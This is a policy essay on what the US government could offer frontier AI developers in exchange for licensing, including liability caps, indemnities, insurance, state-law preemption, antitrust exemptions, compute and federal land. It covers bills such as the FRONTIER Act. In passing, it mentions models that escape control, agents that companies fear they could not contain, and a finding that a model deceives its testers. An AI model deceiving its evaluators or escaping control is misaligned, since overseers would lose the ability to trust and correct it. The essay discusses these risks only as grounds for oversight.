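Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers' safety practices, and that certified developers could have their liability capped. They take the idea from the nuclear industry, where reactor owners had to have a licence, but think it could encourage AI developers to accept rigorous standards voluntarily. They acknowledge that a cap does not limit the harm itself.

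In the example, a $10 billion cap lowers the company's expected payment from $40 million a year to $10 million. The company gains $30 million a year at the victims' expense, and the Treasury pays nothing.

A $50 billion cap on its own gives the company nothing, because the company could never pay more than $40 billion. Its expected payment stays at $40 million. A government that offered such a cap would appear to be making a concession, but victims could still collect as much as before.

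Even the lower cap appears to be worth little compared with the cost of a licence, which was $5 billion in the earlier illustration. Thirty years of savings from the cap would come to only $900 million. A company that feared bankruptcy might value the cap more highly, as would one that thought an accident was more likely. If it put the chance at one in fifty a year, it would expect the cap to save it $600 million a year, or more than $5 billion over nine years. The cap is therefore worth most to the companies that believe their models are most dangerous, and the public most needs those companies to keep their incentive to be careful.

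To see the moral hazard, suppose that a safety measure costs $15 million a year and halves the chance of the accident. The public as a whole would save $50 million a year in expected harm. Without a cap, the company's expected payment would fall by $20 million a year, so it would buy the measure. The $10 billion cap would reduce that saving to $5 million, and the company would not buy the measure because it would cost more than it saved.

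A licensing authority could order the company to take the measure, which is the best argument for tying a liability cap to a licence instead of to a voluntary certificate. But the authority would depend on the company's engineers to tell it that the measure existed, and a cap would make the company less willing to let them.

Much of an AI developer's value rests on investors' hopes for its models, and a catastrophe could destroy those hopes just as the claims arrived. A company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars might therefore be able to pay victims far less than that. If so, a liability cap would have to be quite low to benefit the company, and a low cap would leave victims with very little.

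### An indemnity from the government

A government indemnity could give the company the same benefit without taking it from the victims. Suppose the company pays the first $10 billion and the government promises the other $90 billion. The company again saves $30 million a year on average. The victims, who would have recovered $40 billion without any protection, now recover everything. That is worth another $60 million a year, and the government's expected cost is the sum of the two:

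$30 million + $60 million = $90 million a year

Taxpayers would thus be paying mainly for compensation that the company could never have provided. An indemnity is more honest than a cap because the government that makes the promise bears its cost. But the incentive problem is the same, since the company still stands to lose only $10 billion and would decline the $15 million safety measure unless the authority required it.

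The government could charge a fee, as it did with reactor owners, but a fee that covered the full $90 million would leave the company worse off than having no protection. The indemnity would attract the company only if the fee were less than the $30 million a year that the company saves. In this example, the government would therefore have to subsidize the indemnity for it to work as an inducement, and Congress would have to decide whether better compensation for victims was worth the other $60 million.

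Tran questions whether governments should use public money to back private technological risks that, unlike vaccination, do not clearly produce a public good. Supporters of AI could cite possible medical discoveries or the value of keeping the leading developers in the United States, but supporters of almost any promising industry could make similar claims. An indemnity seems easier to justify for a specific job the government has asked a company to do, such as testing the defences of public infrastructure, than for everything a licensed developer sells.

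Nobody knows how much such a promise would cost. If the true chance of the accident were one in 100, the government's expected cost would be $900 million a year instead of $90 million, and officials have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the chance. The promise would also need limits on who could claim. An American model could harm people in many countries at once, and Tran notes that courts already struggle to decide which country's law applies to such harms. Congress might refuse to compensate foreign victims, but it could not stop a foreign court from ordering the company to pay them out of its assets abroad.

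### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

The most developed proposal, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), borrows several features of nuclear law. It would create special rules for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators could define these events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what was damaged.

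For such an event, the developer's liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that it had been careless. It would also be exclusive, so they could claim only from the developer, not from businesses that used its model. The law would cap the developer's total liability and require it to carry insurance for that liability. Trout wants the cap set well above what a company could pay from its own assets. He thinks a cap far above, say, $200 billion would make developers less active without making them more careful.

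Trout's scheme may be good safety policy, but it is a poor inducement to accept licensing. In the example, a $50 billion cap with full insurance would give the victims $10 billion more than they would recover with no protection. The premium would have to be at least $50 million a year to cover the insurers' expected losses. The company would be at least $10 million a year worse off, because it would be paying to cover liability that it could otherwise have escaped through bankruptcy.

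In return, developers would face less litigation over who was at fault. They could also promise business customers that nobody would sue those customers after a catastrophe, which might help sales. A large customer might value that promise highly if its current contract makes it "solely responsible". But developers have sold their models on those terms, so this benefit probably would not be enough to persuade them.

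Trout's main argument for compulsory insurance is that it turns an uncertain future loss into a bill the company has to pay now. The companies that race ahead are probably those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay according to an outsider's estimate. Insurers would also have reason to inspect their customers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. If the insurer halved the premium for a company that adopted the $15 million safety measure, the company would save $25 million on its premium, so it would buy the measure.

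He points to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American reactors. Reactor owners must join it to get cover from the industry's mutual insurer. The institute once helped force out a utility's chief executive by telling the company's board and the federal regulator about warnings he had ignored. An AI insurer with similar influence could help a licensing authority, because a company that lost its insurance would also lose its permission to operate.

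Other scholars doubt that insurers reliably behave this way. In work that Trout cites, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz point to insurers that set prices too low to win customers and others that encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied the argument to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), drawing on lessons from cybersecurity. Cyber insurance is a worrying comparison because software and attackers change quickly, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones.

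In his 2025 article Trout accepts that insurance creates moral hazard and reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh it. He thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because a company whose product hurts its own customers already loses business. For frontier AI he sets out several conditions:

- The law should require insurance for catastrophes but leave routine risks alone.
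- One specialised insurer should cover the few leading developers, so that no competitor can undercut it by asking fewer questions.
- That insurer should ideally be a mutual, which its policyholders own, so that each developer has a stake in the others' safety.
- Developers should not be able to meet the requirement through a captive, an insurance company that belongs to the firm it insures.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could benefit from a legal duty to buy AI insurance, although it did not fund the article. His conditions answer the complaint about price-cutting but are less convincing on whether developers would police each other. American utilities mostly served separate territories and lost little by sharing what they knew about safety, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and might use the mutual insurer to slow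 a rival down.

Cover of $50 billion would also be hard to raise, because it is a hundred times the $500 million that private insurers now offer for a nuclear site. A mutual could collect the rest from its members after an accident, but there are only a few frontier developers to share the bill. If there were five, each would owe almost $10 billion, possibly when the public had lost confidence in all of them. Trout expects the government to reinsure or indemnify the risks that nobody else can cover, so even his scheme would probably commit the government to paying an uncertain amount.

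Gabriel Weil, a law professor, starts from the same problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) but would use punitive damages to solve it. After a catastrophe the company cannot pay, so he wants courts to charge it for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. In the example, $60 billion of the harm is beyond the company's means. If experts expected 100 smaller accidents of the same kind for every catastrophe, each of them could carry a hundredth of that sum:

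$60 billion ÷ 100 = $600 million

The company could pay this and would have a strong reason to prevent the smaller accidents. But somebody has to estimate the number 100, and a jury has no better way of doing that than an insurer does. Some catastrophes might also happen without a smaller accident first. Weil's approach would make AI companies pay more, so it is more useful to a government that wants to threaten them than to one that wants to offer them something. But it shows what Congress would give up by promising licensees immunity from punitive damages.

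### If Congress makes suing easier

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, who is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

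Several other proposals would also increase AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let victims and attorneys general sue developers under federal law, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. A draft that Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). The bill from Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards despite having reason to know that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The Future of Life Institute has written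 a model state law under which victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove negligence or a defect.

Bills like these would make protection from liability a more valuable offer. The example assumed that victims always win. If they win only a quarter of the time because their cases are hard to prove, the company's expected payment is $10 million a year, and a $10 billion cap saves it $7.5 million of that. If a new law raised the victims' chances to three quarters, the same cap would save the company $22.5 million a year, three times as much.

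That suggests a bargain that gives up less than any of the four forms of protection would on its own. Congress could make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes while letting licensed developers keep today's negligence rules. Licensees would benefit, their victims would be no worse off than they are now, and unlicensed developers would have to pay for more of the harm they cause. The strict rule would not deter a company that could not pay for most of the damage anyway, so it would work better if unlicensed developers also had to carry insurance.

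The politics are harder. Democrats are preparing liability bills for the new Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), but Trump could veto them. Some supporters of tougher liability would also resist trading any of it away. The consumer and children's groups that fought SB 813 said that if AI companies needed regulating, legislators should simply regulate them, as they do the makers of other dangerous products.

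## Relief from state AI laws and antitrust limits

Liability protection leaves either victims or taxpayers to pay for accidents. Congress could also offer two benefits that need little public money and that developers cannot buy. It could displace state AI laws, and it could let competing developers make agreements that antitrust law might forbid.

The president alone cannot displace state AI laws, so only Congress can offer companies lasting relief from them. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

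### What one federal rule is worth

States enacted 131 of 1,134 AI bills in 2025, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions, and even if it is right, it is weak evidence of what a frontier developer would give up for preemption.

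CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, complains that some laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He also worries that states will define AI products differently, and says small firms suffer most.

Frontier developers have less of this problem for now because California, New York and Illinois ask them for similar documents. Preemption would mostly save them some paperwork. It would be worth much more as protection against stricter future state laws. The risk of such laws grew in November, when Democrats won full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues.

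Suppose a company sees a 30% chance that a large state will require approval before release at some point in the next ten years, and that this would cost the company $5 billion. Permanent preemption would be worth:

0.3 × $5 billion = $1.5 billion

If the law is equally likely to come in any of the ten years, three years of preemption would remove only three tenths of the risk and be worth $450 million. This estimate is high, because a state could pass the law in the fourth year instead. The company in the earlier illustration needed $3 billion in benefits to accept a licence. Permanent preemption would provide half of that, and three years of preemption would provide less than a sixth.

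The 2026 proposals would give preemption to every developer, licensed or not, so it could win support for a bill but would not make licensing more attractive. Congress could instead limit preemption to licensed developers. Federally chartered banks are already exempt from some state laws that still bind state-chartered banks.

Companies also get some relief without conceding anything. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But this kind of help is unreliable. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it, and in July 2025 the U.S. Senate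 voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

### The June draft

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It covered frontier models, as well as workers, cybersecurity and research.

Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to check their compliance and judge whether the framework was good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, would license these organizations. A developer that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million a day.

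The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists no power to halt a dangerous model. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to enforce the bill's duties, but a company that had met those duties could release any model.

In return, the draft would displace for three years state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It would leave in place laws on the use of AI, laws of general application and common-law claims. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Trahan's office said the displaced laws would include California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data, part of its law on watermarks, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

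The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the June framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It turns one part of the June draft into a bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* puts it, but the terms changed a good deal on the way. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duty, and companies at each level must also meet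 the duties above it in the table:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards; commission a yearly audit; register |
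| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years | Undergo assessment by a licensed verification organisation at least every six months |

The registration rule is worded like a licence, in that a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and Commerce could not reject it on the grounds that a model was dangerous. A company that ignored the rule would owe $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is trivial for a firm that spends billions.

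Under the bill, verification organisations would need a licence, but developers would not. The Commerce Department would have to approve the organisations' methods and their independence from the industry, and could revoke a licence if models the organisation had verified turned out to be unsafe. In return, the organisations would get immunity from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, a bargain much like the one Congress struck with reactor owners in 1957.

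If an organisation finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, the developer has fourteen days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The bill doesn't itself require the developer to make the recommended changes, but Commerce could write rules that do.

The main power is the Commerce Secretary's emergency order under section 8, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending danger that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must do this by helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

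The company in the earlier example plans to release a model on 1 March that can write attacks on water utilities. If the Secretary reached a preliminary view that the attacks could do that much harm, he could issue a provisional order on 1 March, usually after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would last until 15 April at the latest. The company could demand a hearing, but it could challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. Each renewal would require a new finding, and the company could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington.

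An order could also allow the release on conditions, such as extra safeguards or a restricted group of customers. The company would then be in much the same position as a licensee for that model, but it would need no permission to release a model with no order against it.

Section 8 would be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would value this limit after the orders against Anthropic. But the protection would be incomplete, because an official could cite a different reason, such as the risk of foreign military access that Commerce cited in June.

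Preemption under section 9 is narrower than in the June draft but has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The audit clause also covers any requirement to get approval before releasing a model, if it concerns catastrophic risk. States would therefore lose the power to license frontier models, even though the federal government would not license them either. California's rule on training-data summaries would probably survive, because it is not about catastrophic risk.

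### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Three senators have negotiated a separate bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan reported in September that the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The senators had published no text, but this bill could come closest to a licence if the government ran the tests and companies had to wait for the results.

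Anthropic's draft would give the government the weakest power to intervene, because it requires a judge's order. A developer would have to test its models, publish a safety framework and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. The draft would displace state rules on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June, Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft is consistent with that position only if it would be a strong federal law, which is doubtful because its duties borrow so much from California's.

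| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could halt a model | No power listed | Secretary of Commerce | Federal government, details undecided | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Finding needed | None | Imminent catastrophic risk | Model is unsafe; standard unpublished | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, cyberattack or escaped model |
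| State laws displaced | Those that target model development | Developer duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | State AI laws; scope unpublished | Rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| For how long | Three years | No limit | Unpublished | No limit reported |
| Position in December 2026 | Partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | In the House, under revision | No public text | Private draft |

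None of these proposals would routinely make a company wait for approval, and they are unlikely to pass. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action since. The bill will lapse in January with the current Congress, and Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate agenda when the Democrats take the chamber.

### Preemption before the federal duties begin

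The FRONTIER Act gives no starting date for preemption, so preemption would presumably take effect as soon as the president signed the bill, before most of the federal duties begin. If he signed it on 1 March 2027, states would immediately lose the power to enforce their rules. Commerce would have until 28 August to set up a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. The six-monthly assessments would start up to a year after Commerce licensed the first verification organisation, so they might not begin until late 2028.

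For up to a year, there might be no law requiring developers to publish or follow a safety framework, although California's law does so today. This gap is less alarming because, from the first day, Commerce could issue emergency orders and developers would have to report on new models. California could also argue that its existing duties are not "new" and so survive, but the bill says states may not "adopt or enforce" such rules, and a court would have to decide what that means.

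There would also be a second, permanent gap, because the federal duties cover only companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, while preemption covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A developer just below the threshold would escape both federal and state duties. As training methods improve, smaller models will be able to do what only the largest can do now, but the bill lets officials raise the threshold and not lower it.

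Congress could close the first gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties apply, and the second by limiting preemption to the companies that have those duties. Starting preemption for each company when it receives a licence would do both. Each company would have to follow state rules until then, which would give it a reason to apply for a licence.

A time limit protects the states from a federal law that turns out to be weak. It would also give Congress a fixed date to revisit the bargain, as the expiry dates in the Price-Anderson Act did. But if the June draft's duties had started a year after enactment, as the FRONTIER Act's do, companies would have had both the duties and the relief for only two years. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have overseen the auditors, would also have lost its authority after three years, at the same time as the states regained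 their powers.

### The argument over state power

In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, was among them. He said at a debate in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as child safety and fraud for the states. The FRONTIER Act divides responsibility similarly, although Fiefia's own bill, which covers safety plans and incident reports, would fall on the federal side.

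Brad Carson, who leads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the June draft would turn a minimum standard for AI rules into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law.

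Companies reply that they need one set of rules, but some dislike what they would have to accept in exchange. NetChoice, an industry group, broadly supported the June draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", which it feared would expose trade secrets.

The case for federal rules is stronger for frontier models than for most uses of AI. A company sells the same model in every state, so a strict rule in California could in effect determine what people in Ohio can use. But the states acted because Congress had not, and giving up their laws in exchange for federal duties that Congress might later weaken would be a poor trade.

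Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on 19 November, would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. This "floor preemption" answers Carson's complaint but gives developers almost no reason to accept licensing. A developer that followed the federal law would already satisfy most of the weaker state laws, and it could still face a strict new law in California.

### Agreements between competing developers

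In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but coordination requires other companies, and an agreement with competitors to slow down might be illegal.

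The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies face fines of up to $100 million, and the people responsible face up to ten years in prison. Customers who lose money can sue for three times their loss. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by whether they harm competition more than they help it.

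It is unclear which test a court would apply to an agreement to postpone training a model. Even under the more lenient one, safety might be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Amodei's argument for slowing down is largely that competition is harmful in this way.

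Sharing safety information carries much less antitrust risk, as long as companies do not also share prices or release dates. A 2015 federal law already lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and the June draft would have extended it to 2035. The law is better suited to reports of stolen passwords or server flaws than to findings that a model deceives its testers. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill on "collaboration on adversarial threats and AI security risks". The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, takes its antitrust definitions from the 2015 law.

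Developers can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter offers some reassurance, but the department can change its mind, and the letter does not bind customers or state attorneys general. A separate law protects joint research projects from triple damages if the companies register them, but it mostly excludes agreements that restrict what members research on their own.

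The Defense Production Act provides stronger protection. Under section 708, which does not expire with the rest of the Act, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies to address a threat to national defence. The companies have a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under the agreement. The Attorney General must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Such an agreement might cover a delay in training. But CNA reports that President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", so he is unlikely to sponsor one.

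### An agreement to postpone a training run

Suppose three companies are each about to train a model whose agents they fear they could not contain. They consider waiting six months and using the time for safety work. All the figures here are invented. A company that waited alone would lose $1 billion in sales to the other two. If all three waited, each would lose only $200 million, and each values the lower risk of a disaster at $500 million. No company would wait alone, but each would gain from an agreement:

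$500 million − $200 million = $300 million

Without an exemption, customers could sue on the ground that the delay had kept better and cheaper models off the market. If this had cost them $600 million, the companies would owe three times as much, or $1.8 billion. Suppose their lawyers put the chance of losing at 60%, and the companies would split the bill equally. Each would then expect to pay:

0.6 × $1.8 billion ÷ 3 = $360 million

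That is more than each company gains, so they would not sign. Their executives would also risk prison, and a court could make any one of the three companies pay the whole $1.8 billion.

With an exemption, the companies would sign. Each would gain $300 million, while their customers would lose $600 million without compensation. The exemption would cost the Treasury nothing because the customers would pay for it. The delay might still be good for the public, since a disaster would harm many people besides the companies and their customers.

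The same agreement could be profitable even if there were no danger. Waiting might let each company delay buying expensive chips and keep charging high prices for its old model. All three would then be eager to sign, and an official could not tell whether they were motivated by fear of the danger or by profit. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation was true.

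Congress could reduce the danger by exempting only agreements that an official had approved in advance, each for a named risk and a fixed period. If the agreement in the example expired after six months, the companies would have to show again that the risk was real to extend it. A government lawyer could attend the meetings and end any discussion of prices, customers or wages. Publishing the agreement would let customers and smaller rivals object. The companies should also have to admit any developer that wanted to join, so that they could not use safety rules to exclude newcomers. Congress would also need to leave ordinary antitrust law in place for everything else the companies did, as section 105 of the 1954 Act did for reactor owners.

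Even a careful antitrust exemption would only permit developers to agree to slow down. If three agreed, a fourth could refuse and take their customers, and a company that sold its models in Europe would still have to comply with European competition law. A licensing authority could instead order all four to wait, and they would not need an exemption to obey. The government could offer licensees permission to coordinate on matters the authority had not dealt with, but this would appeal mainly to companies that already wanted to slow down.

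## Computing power, electricity and government contracts

In the 1950s the government could lend reactor owners fuel that no private company could legally sell them. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent is compute (the specialised chips in data centres) and the electricity to run it. Private companies sell both, so a government can offer them as an inducement only if it can supply more than the market does or deliver sooner.

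### Public computing power

The main American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy leads it, and by July 2026 more than 15 federal agencies had together committed over $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

Lux, the mission's first computer, opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026 with just over 4,000 AI chips, as TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* reported. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago is to get two larger machines. Equinox will have 10,000 chips and Solstice 100,000, which would make Solstice the Department of Energy's largest AI computer, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Elon Musk's company xAI already had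 a machine with 100,000 chips of an older type in Memphis in 2024.

The table compares the public machines with three data centres that private companies plan to build on federal land. The figures marked "about" are rough estimates based on an assumed two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment.

| Machine or site | Who would own it | AI chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
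| Lux, Tennessee | Government and the chip maker AMD share the cost and use | 4,000 | About 8 megawatts |
| Equinox, Illinois | Government laboratory | 10,000 | About 20 megawatts |
| Solstice, Illinois | Government laboratory | 100,000 | About 200 megawatts |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Private | About 500,000 | 1,000 megawatts |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Private | About 900,000 | 1,800 megawatts |
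| Portsmouth, Ohio | Private | About 5 million | 10,000 megawatts |

The gap in spending is just as wide. The Paducah project alone would cost over $100 billion, twenty times the federal commitment to Genesis. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend several hundred billion dollars in 2026, mostly on data centres. The National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives academics access to computers and data, has run as a pilot since 2024. The task force that designed the full version estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

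Companies are currently giving compute to the government. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million in contributions to the Genesis Mission from companies and other partners, including computing time and access to AI models. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that by November the mission's director, Darío Gil, was citing $2.5 billion. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that Microsoft promised $60 million, including $40 million in cloud and AI credits for researchers. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed collaboration agreements with the mission. A government is therefore unlikely to win these companies over by offering them time on computers they are helping to supply.

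Public compute could matter a great deal to a smaller developer. Suppose the government lent a start-up all of Equinox for 90 days, and that renting such chips costs $3 an hour each:

10,000 chips × 2,160 hours × $3 = $65 million

A start-up that had raised $200 million would save almost a third of its money, while a developer that spends $10 billion a year on AI would save less than 1% of its budget. The developers that public compute could sway are therefore universities, non-profit groups and start-ups, most of which would fall below the threshold for a frontier licence anyway.

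It might still be worth letting companies that publish their model weights train on a publicly owned computer if they agree to have the model tested before publication, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Some developers would then have their models tested years before they grew large enough to need a licence.

### Federal land, and the conditions Trump removed

In January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden offered developers something close to the bargain this history suggests. His order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites, if possible, and lease them to companies for data centres capable of training frontier models. The sites were meant to have all their permits by the end of 2025 and run at full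 capacity by the end of 2027.

Several of the lease terms concerned the models themselves. The companies would have had to:

- protect model weights to security standards chosen by the government;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, to help it study the risks of any model trained, stored or run at the site;
- take part in regular assessments of what those models meant for national security;
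- sell the government access to the models for national-security work on terms at least as good as the market's.

If the model that can write attacks on water utilities had been trained at one of these sites, the institute would have had a good chance of finding out before 1 March. But the testing agreement would not have let the institute stop the release, and a company could have avoided the agreement by training the model somewhere else.

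The government asked a lot for what it was offering. Tenants would have paid full market price for the land and covered the cost of environmental reviews and new power lines. They would also have had to buy enough new clean electricity to match the data centre's use hour by hour. The main benefit was speed, and a company with a good private site might not have needed it.

Trump revoked the order in July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) gives the order's "DEI and climate requirements" as the reason, but the revocation also removed its testing and security terms. The replacement, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), kept the offer of land and added faster permits and financial support. A project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million,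 if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, or if officials designate it. The new order sets no conditions on the safety of AI models.

The order speeds up permits by telling agencies to create new exemptions from environmental review and to seek one general consultation on endangered species that covers ten years of similar construction. Federal loans and grants worth less than half of a project's cost will normally not trigger an environmental review. Old industrial sites with polluted ground also get special help. These changes may save a developer months, and they are open to any developer building at the required scale.

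The Energy Department has since made deals at some of its old nuclear sites. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes the largest, at Portsmouth, where a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank plans a 10-gigawatt data centre and will spend $4.2 billion on power lines with the local utility. The investment firm Brookfield will develop the Paducah site and expects to finish in 2031, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

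Both announcements cite the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which companies pay for the power infrastructure they need so that other customers don't have to. Neither announcement mentions conditions on the AI models, but the pledge shows that the administration is willing to attach terms to the use of federal land when it cares about the issue.

The land itself is worth little. At an assumed $50,000 an acre, the whole Paducah site of about 3,550 acres would be worth $178 million, or less than 0.2% of the project's cost. Developers want the site for its existing power lines, water supply and fibre connections.

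A lease gives the government some of the powers of a licensing authority, as the fuel loans of 1954 did. When the Department of Energy (2025) invited proposals for Oak Ridge, the terms let officials enter the property, refuse a sublease, and end the lease in circumstances the lease would define. But the tenant had to take the land as it was and arrange and pay for its own grid connection. One of the two plots was the footprint of the mile-long wartime K-25 uranium plant, and a data centre there would have had to convey the scale of the former building. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the department was not accepting the proposals it had asked for.

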